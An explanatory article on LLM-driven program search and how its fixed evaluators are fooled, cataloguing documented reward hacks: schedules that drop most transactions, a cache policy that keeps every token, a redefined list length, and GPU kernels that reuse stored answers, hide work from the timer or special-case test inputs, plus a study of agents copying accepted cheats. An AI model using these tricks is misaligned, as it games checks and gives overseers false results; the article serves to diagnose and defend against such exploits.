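# Reliability of LLM-Written Search Programs When a Fixed Evaluator Is the Only Check

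## How program search with a fixed evaluator works

Program search is an automatic way to find algorithms. A large language model (LLM) writes or edits computer programs, called candidates. A fixed piece of software, called the evaluator, runs and scores each candidate, and the scores determine which ones go back to the model as material for the next attempt. The method suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to grade, such as packing items into few containers, assigning jobs to machines, or constructing a mathematical object larger than any known one. The aim is often a heuristic, a fast rule that gives good answers to a hard problem but does not guarantee the best ones.

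A run can produce between a hundred and a million candidates, and nobody reads most of them. The evaluator is usually the only check, and if it gives a wrong score, nothing else in the search corrects it.

The best-known systems differ mainly in how much code they change and how many attempts they need. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which evolves one short Python function and draws about a million samples from a small, fast model. *Evolution of Heuristics* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) introduced EoH, in which the model describes a heuristic in plain language before writing the code. Its bin-packing search generated about 2,000 candidates. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presented Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. AlphaEvolve edits whole files of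 up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. Two open-source systems follow the same design. *OpenEvolve* (2025) appeared six days after Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced the original. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) focused on reducing the number of attempts and found a record packing of 26 circles in a square with 150. The method is now also used in ordinary engineering. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists chip design, database storage and delivery routing among its uses.

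### One turn of the loop

Online bin packing was one of FunSearch's first problems. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must immediately go into a bin of fixed capacity. The goal is to use few bins. A common hand-written rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. In FunSearch, the candidate is a function that takes the item and the space left in every bin and returns a priority for each bin. Fixed code around the function, called the skeleton, then places the item in the bin with the highest priority.

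A turn starts with the choice of parents, the earlier programs that the model will build on. FunSearch divides its stored programs into separate populations, or islands, picks one island at random, and groups the programs on it by score. It then chooses group *i* with probability proportional to exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*), where *s*ᵢ is the group's score and *T* is a "temperature" that sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. EoH favours high-scoring programs less strongly. It ranks its *N* programs and picks the program ranked *r* with probability proportional to 1/(*r* + *N*), so with the 20 programs used for bin packing, the best is only about twice as likely to become a parent as the worst.

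The system then puts the parent programs into a prompt. FunSearch uses two parents, sorts them by score, labels them version 0 and version 1, and adds a function header for version 2, leaving the body for the model to write. AlphaEvolve's prompts are longer and can include instructions, relevant literature and the scores of earlier programs. The model usually returns a list of edits to the current code.

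Next, the evaluator runs the new program on a set of instances, which are concrete inputs such as a list of items to pack. It discards the program if the program exceeds the time or memory limit or produces invalid output. Otherwise, it scores the result on each instance, combines the scores into one number, often the mean, and sends the program to the database, where it may later become a parent.

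Both systems select again when they remove programs from the database. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the half of its islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from a top program on a surviving island. EoH adds up to 5*N* new heuristics per generation and keeps only the best *N*, so for bin packing at most 20 out of 120 survive. This removal is much stricter than the choice of parents, but both depend on the same evaluator score.

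Some systems add a language model as a judge. ShinkaEvolve uses one to judge whether a near-duplicate program is meaningfully new, and AlphaEvolve can use one to grade qualities such as simplicity. These judgments steer the search, but they don't establish that a program does its job.

### What the evaluator contains

An evaluator has four parts, though in the code they may all sit inside one function.

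For bin packing, Liu and colleagues used five instances, each a list of 5,000 items to be packed into bins of capacity 100. The item sizes were drawn from a Weibull distribution (a standard family of skewed distributions). All the bin-packing scores that guided the search came from these five lists.

The second is the validity check, which decides whether an output counts as an answer at all. The more freedom the candidate has, the more the check must cover. In FunSearch's search for cap sets (described below), the candidate only ranks the possible vectors, and the skeleton rejects any that would break the rules. AlphaEvolve's heuristic for Google's data centres similarly ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job, so a bad ranking wastes capacity but cannot produce an impossible assignment. When a candidate writes the complete answer itself, there is no such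 safeguard, and the check must anticipate every way an answer can be incomplete. Failure to do this led to the transaction-scheduling error discussed in the next section.

Writing that check can take anywhere from hours to many months. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that preparing a mathematical problem usually takes no more than a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes subject experts who spent many months working out the hidden constraints that would guide AlphaEvolve toward valid solutions. Both works concern mathematics, but the few hours cover a problem's initial setup, while the experts spent months on repeated revision because many details of an experiment emerge only after it starts.

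The third part is the measurement. EoH divides a lower bound on the number of bins by the number the candidate used, so a packing with 2,020 bins against a bound of 2,000 scores about 0.990. Because this score comes from counting bins, the same packing always gets the same score. When AlphaEvolve optimised the matrix multiplication code used to train Google's Gemini models, the measurement was running time on real chips, which varies from one run to the next.

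Finally, an evaluator may return several numbers, and AlphaEvolve can optimise more than one, but something has to determine which of two programs ranks higher. In an example on OpenEvolve's package page, a value named "combined_score" determines the ranking. If the combined score is an average, it can hide the fact that a program does very well on two lists and badly on the other three. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, advises returning both the detailed and the aggregate scores, and computing them in ordinary code rather than with a language model.

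### A single object and a reusable program

The same loop yields two quite different products, and they need different evidence.

Sometimes the user wants only one object. A cap set, for example, is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 in which no three different vectors add up to zero, counting modulo 3. FunSearch found one with 512 vectors in eight dimensions, which was larger than any previously known. For each of the 130,816 pairs of vectors in the set, exactly one third vector would bring the sum to zero, and a computer confirms that this vector is absent. Only 4 of 140 seeds, or independent runs of the search, reached 512. This low success rate affects how much computation the search needs, but it doesn't weaken the result, because a correct check of the set is enough to establish that it is valid.

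This holds even when the search evolves elaborate programs. In what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, each AlphaEvolve candidate is a search procedure with a fixed time budget, perhaps 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best object it finds. The program may be unreadable and useless on any other problem, and researchers can discard it once they have the object.

A bin-packing rule, however, will be used on items that have not arrived yet, so good results on five lists are only a sample of what it will do. The usual precaution is to test the result on a held-out set of instances that played no part in the search. Novikov and colleagues searched for the matrix code using half of the input shapes they had collected and tested it on the other half. FunSearch's packing rules also had separate test instances, on which they beat best fit.

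For some mathematical problems, a stronger remedy is a proof that covers the cases the evaluator never tried. Georgiev and colleagues also ran AlphaEvolve in a "generalizer mode", where the program must solve a problem for every size *n* and the evaluator tests it on a range of sizes. For one geometric problem over finite fields, the search produced a general construction, a second AI system proved that it works, and a third put the proof into a form that a computer could verify. Such proofs are rarely available for packing rules, because what matters is a rule's average performance on future items, which depends on what those items turn out to be.

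### Four sources of error in a score

The gap between a program's score and its usefulness in practice can be divided into four parts. This division is only a way to organize the evidence, and the systems described above do not compute it.

Write *q*(*x*) for the program's true quality on instance *x*, in the same units as the score, and suppose that the evaluator averages over its instances. Five quantities follow:

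- *S* is the score that the evaluator reported.
- *M* is the mean score it would report if it ran the same program on the same instances many times.
- *C* is the correct score on those instances, the average of *q*(*x*) over them.
- *K* is the average of *q*(*x*) over all instances of the kind from which the evaluator's instances came.
- *U* is the average of *q*(*x*) over the instances met in use.

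Then

*S* − *U* = (*S* − *M*) + (*M* − *C*) + (*C* − *K*) + (*K* − *U*).

The intermediate quantities cancel, so the equation is true whatever their values. The first bracket is measurement noise, the random variation in a single run. The second is scoring error, which repetition does not remove. It occurs when, for example, the evaluator credits invalid output or measures the wrong thing. If the evaluator reports no failure when this happens, the error is silent. The third bracket is sampling error on the chosen instances. For a program picked in advance, this error is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, but a search that tunes programs to those instances pushes it upward. The program is then overfitted, meaning that it does better on the instances used in the search than on fresh ones of the same kind. The last bracket is distribution shift, the effect of using the program on a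 different kind of instance.

Take two invented scheduling programs, scored on ten instances by the percentage of time they save against an existing scheduler.

| Quantity | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| *S*, reported score | 12.0 | 7.0 |
| *M*, mean over repeated runs | 11.0 | 7.2 |
| *C*, correct score on the ten instances | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| *K*, average on instances of the same kind | 6.5 | 7.0 |
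| *U*, average in use | 4.0 | 6.0 |

Program A leaves one of the ten schedules unfinished. The evaluator credits it with a 30 percent saving on that schedule instead of zero, which adds 3.0 points to the mean. A's total gap is 1.0 + 3.0 + 1.5 + 2.5 = 8.0 points, and B's is −0.2 + 0 + 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.0. B performs two points better in use, but the search keeps A.

Errors can also be negative and cancel one another, so a score that matches performance in use does not prove that the evaluator is sound. The size of each part depends on the order of the steps. Moving to the real workload first and correcting the scoring afterwards would give the same total with different shares.

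For a single object, there is no wider population of inputs, so *C*, *K* and *U* are equal and the last two brackets are zero. If the check is also deterministic, there is no noise either, and only scoring error remains.

### Why selection makes the errors matter

Evaluator errors harm the search when they differ between candidates. If the evaluator overstated every program's score by two points, the ranking would stay the same and the search would be unaffected. When errors vary, a program can score highly because it is good or because the error is large and in its favour, and the search selects on the score alone. Among equally good candidates, it picks the one with the largest error in its favour.

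A search that tests many candidates is likely to hit even rare flaws in its evaluator. Suppose each candidate has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a fault in the validity check. The chance that at least one does is about 1.5 percent in a search with 150 candidates and about 18 percent with 2,000, and with a million it is practically certain. Real candidates are not independent, which makes the fault more likely to recur once it has appeared. The program that triggered it scores well and becomes a parent, so later prompts show its code to the model as an example to improve on. Under FunSearch's rule for choosing parents, a group of programs whose score exceeds another's by three times the temperature is chosen about twenty times as often.

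Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the intended task. In this setting, random variation and a faulty evaluator are enough to produce it, even without any intention by the model. Researchers in evolutionary computation recorded such cases before language models were used for program search. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an attempt to repair a faulty sorting program that instead produced a program returning an empty list, which passed the test because an empty list is never out of order. In another case, a candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the test then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.

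Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in their own checks too, so more capable models have not removed the problem. The final score doesn't show when this has happened. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four such systems for *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* They point out that a best score may reflect a new algorithm, better settings for an old one, a recombination of ideas the model already had, or overfitting to the evaluator. They also found that, although each run had 100 iterations, the median winning program was only six steps from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on programming contests. With so few steps, one edit that exploits a fault in the evaluator can account for much of a typical winner's apparent progress.

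## Validity checks that accept incomplete or empty answers

A validity check can run without error on every candidate and still accept an answer that leaves out most of the work. If leaving work out also raises the score, the search favours programs that do so. Researchers have found this fault in two published searches, one for a database scheduler and one for a rule that saves memory in language models. In each case, one more line of code in the evaluator would have caught the error.

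### A schedule that left out 297 of 300 transactions

A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database carries out as one unit. Transactions that need the same data can delay each other, so the order of a batch affects its makespan, the time until the last transaction finishes. In the scheduling task, a candidate receives a batch and returns an order for it. In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), Cheng, Liu and colleagues describe an OpenEvolve program that estimates the delay caused by conflicts between pairs of transactions and cuts the makespan by 60 percent compared with an earlier method.

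Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three search systems on this task with 40 seeds each, as part of a study of how seeds and iterations affect rankings. Besides OpenEvolve they used AdaEvolve, which shifts its effort toward lines of search that have recently improved, and EvoX, which also evolves its own rule for choosing parents. The evaluator has three workloads of 100 transactions each and computes

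score = 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan).

Before it does so, a function named `validate_schedule` tests whether the returned list is a permutation of the transaction numbers it contains. The function never compares the list with the workload. A list containing only transaction 17 is a permutation of itself, so it passes, as does any other list without repeats. The best program from each system shows the effect:

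| Search system | Best score | Makespan | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's best program schedules one transaction from each workload and skips the other 99. The evaluator marks this schedule as fully valid and computes its score as 1,000,000/(1 + makespan). The makespan is 46, so the score is 21,277, almost five times the 4,386 that EvoX's complete schedule gets with a makespan of 227. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 seeds ended this way. Most studies run one to three seeds, and three seeds drawn at random from these 40 would include a faulty one only about 15 percent of the time.

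The flaw in OpenEvolve's best program is harder to notice. The program completes two workloads but drops about 45 of the 100 transactions in the third. Its score is 13 percent above EvoX's, a gain that a reader could easily mistake for better scheduling. A score more than four times as high as any before it would give more reason to inspect the program.

Repeating the measurement does not correct inflated scores. Oved and colleagues reran each seed's best program to remove random variation, and the scores stayed inflated. In the terms of the previous section, the inflation is scoring error, *M* − *C*.

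The same check would also pass an empty list. If the simulator then returned a makespan of zero, the score would be 1,000,000.

### A cache policy that discarded nothing

When a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in a key-value cache and reuses them for each token it writes. For long prompts, the cache can take up as much memory as the model. An eviction policy saves memory by choosing which tokens' entries to keep. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to search for such policies, scoring each one by how well a model performed on a set of long-prompt tests after the policy had shrunk its cache.

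Two of the researchers' runs produced policies that scored 95.6 at a setting that should have removed 88 percent of the cache, while the model scored 95.7 with the full cache. The researchers found the tiny loss suspicious, checked which tokens the policies kept, and discovered that both kept all of them.

The original code ended with `np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]`. The function returns every token position, with the *k* highest-scoring ones last, and the slice `[-k:]` keeps only those *k*. The language model removed the slice in an edit, so the policy returned every position. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens, it returned 4,096 positions instead of about 490, and the evaluator did not count them.

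Poudel and colleagues restored the slice in both programs, which had received identical scores, and tested them again. One scored 68.2 and the other 27.0, while the best hand-designed policy in the same test scored 70.6. The earlier scores were identical because, when a policy keeps every token, its ranking of the tokens has no effect on the model's answers. For the same reason, the search could no longer improve the ranking.

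A separate run of 1,500 iterations failed in a similar way. At iteration 1,073, its best program scored about 90.7 with 83 percent of the cache removed, close to the researchers' best policy, which scored 91.2. At iteration 1,264, a program that scored 95.6 replaced it. The slice was missing again, this time from a function marked as off-limits by comments in the starting program. OpenEvolve's default prompt did not mention those markers, and the code that applies the model's edits did not enforce them. The search discarded the genuine program, so the researchers had to return to iteration 1,073 for the result they report.

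### Output contracts

Poudel and colleagues responded by tightening the output contract, the set of conditions that every output must meet before the evaluator measures its quality. A policy that picks tokens one by one must return exactly as many positions as the budget allows, with no repeats and all within the prompt. The evaluator records a violation as invalid output rather than as low quality, because a penalty may be too small. Even if a penalty halved the score of 21,277, the result would still be more than twice the score of EvoX's complete schedule.

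The same three conditions would have fixed the scheduling evaluator, whose check ruled out repeats but not missing entries. A list with exactly 100 entries, no repeats and only numbers from the workload must contain every transaction once.

Neither evaluator counted the items returned. The scheduler returned too few, because a shorter list finishes sooner, and the cache policy returned too many, because a model answers better with more of its cache. Evaluators most need to check the conditions that a program can score better by breaking. These conditions are often what make the problem hard, since scheduling is easy if the program may skip transactions and compression is easy if it may keep everything.

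A contract can still accept an answer that exceeds the budget. Some cache policies keep tokens in blocks, so the number they keep cannot match the budget exactly. For these policies, the contract requires that the kept positions be unique and within range, that there be at least one, and that every prompt in a batch have the same number. A policy that keeps the whole cache meets these conditions. The contract relies on the block-selection code to set the right number, which is safe only if the candidate cannot change that code. Poudel and colleagues therefore also propose rejecting edits outside the permitted region and testing for outputs that keep the whole cache.

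Even an exact count can fail if the candidate controls the object the evaluator counts. One of the 11 mathematicians interviewed for *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length". In Python, a program can define its own type of list and choose what the built-in length function returns for it. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but here it exploited the evaluator through the answer it returned. The study also mentions candidates that return an unexpected type of value to obtain a high score. An evaluator can guard against both by copying the items into its own plain list, checking that each is an ordinary number, and using only that copy for the remaining checks and the score.

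### How an inflated score spreads

An invalid program does more harm when it becomes a parent. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, warn that a single inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless. Their search, whose settings follow OpenEvolve's, has five islands with at most five programs each. It picks a parent from the top 20 percent of an island with probability 0.7 and from the rest otherwise. On a full island, the top 20 percent is one program, so an invalid program with the highest score would be chosen in 70 percent of the picks from that island.

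Suppose that a faulty program reaches first place, that all its offspring inherit the fault, and that each of them replaces an honest program. The chance that the next parent is faulty starts at 0.7 and rises to 0.775, 0.85 and 0.925 as faulty programs fill the lower places. The expected number of new candidates before the whole island is faulty is

1/0.7 + 1/0.775 + 1/0.85 + 1/0.925 ≈ 5.

After every 50 candidates, the system copies the best programs on each island to its neighbours in a ring. The fault would reach all five islands after two rounds of copying if copies go both ways around the ring, or four if they go one way. Those rounds would take at most 100 or 200 candidates respectively, and runs with the stronger of the two models tested produced between 338 and 742. The fault would spread more slowly in a real search, because some edits would repair it or break the program.

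The experiments showed less harm than the warning suggests. Ishibashi and colleagues searched for ways to pack 26 circles into a square, where the best known sum of radii is about 2.636. Without screening for exploits, the stronger model produced programs with scores above 10 billion. But after the researchers removed every score above 3, the best remaining result was 2.63599, the same as the best from the runs with screening. The inflated scores did not stop these searches from finding an excellent packing, though there were only two runs per setting. The cache search gives clearer evidence of harm, because a faulty program displaced a genuine one.

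Language models can also spread a fault by imitating earlier programs they read. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in teams of coding agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer. Only a program written to get around that test could pass, and the instructions forbade this. The agents could also read their teammates' code, with each submission labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Rejection gave limited protection in another experiment, where an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but 34 percent of the agents that then saw the rejected code still cheated.

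A high-scoring parent in a prompt resembles an accepted submission, so a similar effect is plausible in program search. The result for rejected code also suggests that showing the model failed attempts as warnings is risky, because the model may copy an exploit among them. The percentages are unlikely to carry over, because no program could pass all the tests in Vaid's tasks without cheating, whereas a program search usually leaves room for legitimate improvement. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 was shown an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

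### Accident and intent

The missing slice looks like an accident. It is five characters long, and the model that removed it in the 1,500-iteration run was fairly small, had its reasoning mode switched off, and had not been told that the function was off-limits. A new type of list with a false length is much harder to write by mistake. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against cheating, and in their written reasoning they often cited the earlier acceptance as justification. The nearly empty schedule could have come from either a faulty loop or a model that had noticed the gap in the check.

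The evaluator gives a score of 95.6 to a policy that keeps the whole cache, whether the model dropped the slice carelessly or on purpose. The effects on parent selection and the published result are also the same.

Intent matters for predicting how often such errors will occur. Careless mistakes should become rarer as models improve, while deliberate exploits may become more common. Ishibashi and colleagues had a second agent check the candidate programs for exploits. It flagged 7.8 and 16.6 percent of the stronger model's programs in two configurations and none of the weaker model's. This pattern fits deliberate exploitation better than carelessness, but the evidence is weak. The weaker model wrote only about 100 programs per run, and it was also the reviewer, so it may have missed the kinds of faults it makes itself.

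Intent also affects which precautions work. A sentence in the prompt may be enough to stop a model from changing code it did not know was off-limits, but many of Vaid's agents broke a rule they had been given. A count catches a missing slice, but a model that is trying to pass the check may change what the evaluator counts. It is safer to design the evaluator to withstand deliberate exploits, because it will then also catch accidental ones.

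### Effects on published comparisons

On the scheduling task with 40 seeds, AdaEvolve ranked first, OpenEvolve second and EvoX third. The more transactions a system's best program left out, the higher the system ranked. AdaEvolve's best program left out 297, OpenEvolve's about 45 and EvoX's none.

The averages are affected as well. A single AdaEvolve seed scores 4,766 on average, compared with 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. If both faulty seeds scored 21,277, the other 38 averaged

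(40 × 4,766 − 2 × 21,277) / 38 ≈ 3,897,

and without the faulty seeds AdaEvolve falls from first place to last. It would stay last unless the second faulty seed scored below about 8,700. This still doesn't establish the true order, because other seeds of any of the three systems may have dropped transactions too. The error probably also distorts the study's advice on how long to run a search. Oved and colleagues report that AdaEvolve reaches its best result on this task by iteration 40 and that further iterations are wasted, but iteration 40 may simply be the point by which the exploit had appeared.

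They kept the faulty programs in their tables so that their numbers would remain comparable with earlier work, and they explain the problem openly. Those earlier comparisons often rest on very small margins. Tanveer (2026), in *LEVI*, a search system that leaves most edits to small models, collected the best published scores on the task. Each is 1,000,000 divided by a whole number, up to rounding, so the formula can be run backwards to recover the makespan:

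| System | Published score | Implied makespan |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 3,984.1 | 250 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,273.5 | 233 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 4,329.0 | 230 |
| EvoX | 4,347.83 | 229 |
| AdaEvolve | 4,348.0 | 229 |
| LEVI | 4,464.29 | 223 |

AdaEvolve's lead over ShinkaEvolve is one unit of makespan, and its apparent lead over EvoX is only rounding. *AdaEvolve* (Cemri, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the system, nevertheless cites the increase from 4,329 to 4,348 when discussing the tasks where the system gained most. EvoX's complete schedule runs 300 transactions in 227 units, or about three quarters of a unit each, so a program that dropped one or two transactions could gain as much as AdaEvolve's published lead.

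There is no evidence that any program in this table did so. A complete schedule has reached 4,386, so most of these scores are clearly attainable with complete schedules, and LEVI's may reflect a better one. But the scores alone don't show whether a schedule is complete, so someone would have to run the programs and count the transactions.

The benchmark remains in use. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) appeared a month after Oved and colleagues described the error. It reports a score of 4,348 against a human reference of 2,725 and treats the task as one that can distinguish search methods. A few missing transactions could not explain that gap, which corresponds to a fall in makespan from 366 to 229, but they could change the ranking of methods that score close to 4,348.

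A search method can also outscore another by finding the evaluator's faults faster, without finding better programs. In *AIChilles*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) reported hidden faults in evolved programs, including transaction schedulers, to the developers of AdaEvolve and of Engram, a similar system. The developers acknowledged that when only the score counts, a stronger search may exploit it more aggressively and expose gaps in the evaluator.

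If researchers have saved their programs, they can add the missing check and rescore the programs without new language model calls. This corrects the scores but doesn't show what the search would have found under a sound evaluator, because the affected seeds used part of their budget refining invalid programs. Those seeds need a fresh run, or at least a return to their best valid candidate, as Poudel and colleagues did with iteration 1,073.

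## Wrong timings and weak output checks in code written to run fast

Many program searches aim to make code faster, so their evaluators must measure speed as well as correctness. A complete answer in the right format can still earn a false score, because the timer may miss part of the work or the test inputs may let a wrong program pass. The best-documented cases involve GPU kernels. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations in parallel, and a kernel is a small program that runs on it, for example to multiply two matrices. Neural networks do most of their work in kernels, so faster kernels make them cheaper to train and use.

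### How a benchmark scores a kernel

KernelBench, the most widely used benchmark for this task, has 250 problems: 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 complete networks. Each problem comes with a reference program in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. The language model has to write a kernel, usually in CUDA (NVIDIA's GPU programming platform), that gives the same output in less time.

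Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, describe a typical scoring procedure. The evaluator compiles the kernel, runs it and the reference on random inputs, and accepts the kernel if the two outputs agree to within a small tolerance. It then runs the kernel three times to warm up the chip, times ten more runs and takes their mean. The score is

speedup = reference time / kernel time,

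so a kernel that takes 2 milliseconds against a reference time of 3 scores 1.5×.

This procedure can produce a misleading score in two ways. The correctness check and the timing use separate runs, so a kernel can pass the check and then skip the work in the timed run. Because the score is a ratio, a slow reference also raises it just as much as a fast kernel does.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a program search for kernels. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop much like those of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. In each round, several language models receive up to five earlier correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, and propose four new ones.

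The company said that its kernels often ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch. The results page for *The AI CUDA Engineer* listed speedups of 381× for one normalisation operation and 147× for multiplying triangular matrices. The median speedup was much smaller, at 1.34× over all 250 KernelBench problems and 1.52× over the 186 on which the kernel at least matched PyTorch.

Sakana AI already knew that the system could cheat. It had thrown out some early results in which the system reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run, as Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The researchers had also checked their top kernels on a range of inputs. But within days a Twitter user, @main_horse, tested the published kernels and discovered another fault. The system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code"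 that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, as the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported on 24 February.

Sakana AI confirmed this, apologised and said the system could also exploit the benchmark's tasks in other ways. Its statement says the memory exploit worked in "a number of cases", while the amended paper says "a small percentage of cases". Neither gives a count. The amended paper reports the same medians as the results page, which is plausible, since a few false results would hardly move a median. However, the headline claims came from the most extreme results, where false scores are most likely to be found.

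In September 2025, the company published a stricter benchmark called robust-kbench. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) first ran a newer version of their search on KernelBench's 200 simpler problems and got an average speedup of 3.13×. After they removed 88 problems they judged flawed, the average fell to 1.49×. If both figures are ordinary means, the removed problems averaged about 5.2×.

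They flagged 74 of the 88 because the reference program does unnecessary work. In one problem, the reference uses a full matrix multiplication to multiply a diagonal matrix by a full one, when it only needs to scale each row by a number. The search's kernel scaled the rows and scored 51×. Another problem runs a long calculation and then applies softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The list has only one entry, so its share is always 1 and the final output is the same constant for any input. A kernel that wrote out this constant scored 124×.

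Both kernels give the right answer, so a better output check would not have rejected them. Zhang and colleagues dealt with the same difficulty by dropping three problems whose correct output is always zero. GPT-5.5 had noticed this and returned zeros, for speedups of 71×, 34× and 235×. KernelBench results are often averaged as geometric means, which dampen extreme values. Even so, compared with three kernels that merely matched PyTorch, these three would raise the mean over 100 problems by about 14 percent:

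(71 × 34 × 235)^(1/100) ≈ 1.14.

### Stored answers and work outside the timer

A timing is only meaningful if the kernel computes its answer afresh in every timed run. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), which presents an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 kernel problems, reports many submissions that did not. The researchers ran teams of AI agents in rounds and passed the valid solutions from each round to the next, a process resembling program search. Some submissions computed the answer during the correctness check, stored it and returned the copy during the timed runs. An evaluator can prevent this by changing the inputs and their memory addresses between runs. It must also prevent the kernel from accessing the reference implementation's answer, or the kernel may pass the check without computing anything.

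The timer must also cover all the work. A GPU takes its tasks from queues while the main program keeps running, and a timer attached to one queue does not measure work in another. Some submissions moved their work to a queue outside the timer. Others returned a placeholder that did the calculation only when the evaluator inspected it, and some replaced the timing functions.

In one case, a submission recorded a sequence of GPU operations so it could replay them. The first pass gave the correct answer. But one library had sent its work to a queue that the recording did not cover, so the replays did nothing and finished almost instantly.

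Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent of the total:

| Reason for rejection | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated at lower precision than the problem required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Moved work to a queue outside the timer | 100 | 2.5% |
| Reused a stored answer | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

The most common fault is using arithmetic with fewer digits, which is faster but less accurate, and a loose tolerance in the output check lets the error pass. The table includes only the faults that the researchers caught using checks during the run and a language model that read the code, so the true share may be higher.

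### Test inputs that are too alike

ReLU, a common neural network operation, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. KernelBench draws its test numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output is identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that recognised the exact size of the test input and returned it unchanged, for a speedup of 374×. For inputs of any other size, the program ran a proper ReLU kernel.

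Because of that fallback, the program works correctly on all other sizes, so testing more sizes, as robust-kbench does, would not reveal the exploit. An input of the original size that contains negative numbers does reveal it.

Zhang and colleagues therefore tested each kernel on the original input and on the same input multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. They gave seven leading models five attempts at each problem and counted the fastest correct one. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one model's kernel passed the standard test and failed a hidden one. Multiplying by −1 exposed the most failures. On single operations, the hidden tests cut GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.37× to 1.17×.

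The hidden tests also caught faults that look like honest mistakes. One GPT-5.5 kernel computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This needs only one pass through the data, but it subtracts two large, nearly equal numbers, which loses precision. The error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs and reached 0.236 when the inputs were three times larger. A search that rewards speed will tend to favour the one-pass formula unless the tests include inputs on which that formula fails.

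Some wrong kernels passed all four tests. Zhang and colleagues had two language models read the code of 453 kernels that passed and beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and a manual review found that four of them, or 0.9 percent of the 453, were exploits. One of the models also flagged eight others, which the researchers describe as incorrect simplifications that happened to stay within the tolerance. Counting these, at least 12 of the 453 kernels were wrong, or 2.6 percent.

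One of the four, a kernel written by the model Kimi K2.6, passed and scored 8.3× even though it was wrong. It was supposed to average about a billion terms, each a prediction multiplied by a target, but it paired the predictions with the wrong targets. Because all the test numbers were random and independent, the average still came out almost the same, even when the inputs were multiplied by 3 or −1. Inputs in which predictions and targets are related, as they are in real use, would probably have exposed the error.

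### Kernels that never run or hardly matter

A program can also contain a kernel but leave all the work to PyTorch. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in reinforcement learning, where the evaluator's score changes the language model instead of selecting parent programs. An earlier model, AutoTriton, had learned under a rule that gave no reward to programs without the label that marks a function as a kernel, but the rule did not require the program to use that function. AutoTriton still exploited gaps of this kind in about 10 percent of its answers to KernelBench's single-operation problems.

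Liu, Xu and colleagues recorded which kernels ran and rejected any program that ran none. Without this check, their model stopped improving after about 50 training steps.

A program can pass that check by running a trivial kernel. In one example, the new kernel took up only 0.014 percent of the GPU's time and PyTorch did the rest, so making the kernel faster could not have noticeably sped up the program. Such a program has a speedup of about 1.0× over PyTorch, and a small timing difference can make it count as beating PyTorch. AutoTriton matched or beat PyTorch in 30.6 percent of its answers on chains of operations, but only 9.2 percent were at least 1.2 times as fast.

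Liu, Xu and colleagues responded by adding a reward for the share of GPU time spent in the new kernels. That share was 86 percent in a better solution that merged several operations into one kernel. They also capped the rewarded speedup at 3×, so a false 374× earns no more than a real 3×. The cap limits the damage from an exploit but doesn't remove the incentive, because a false speedup can still earn the highest possible reward.

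### Slow baselines

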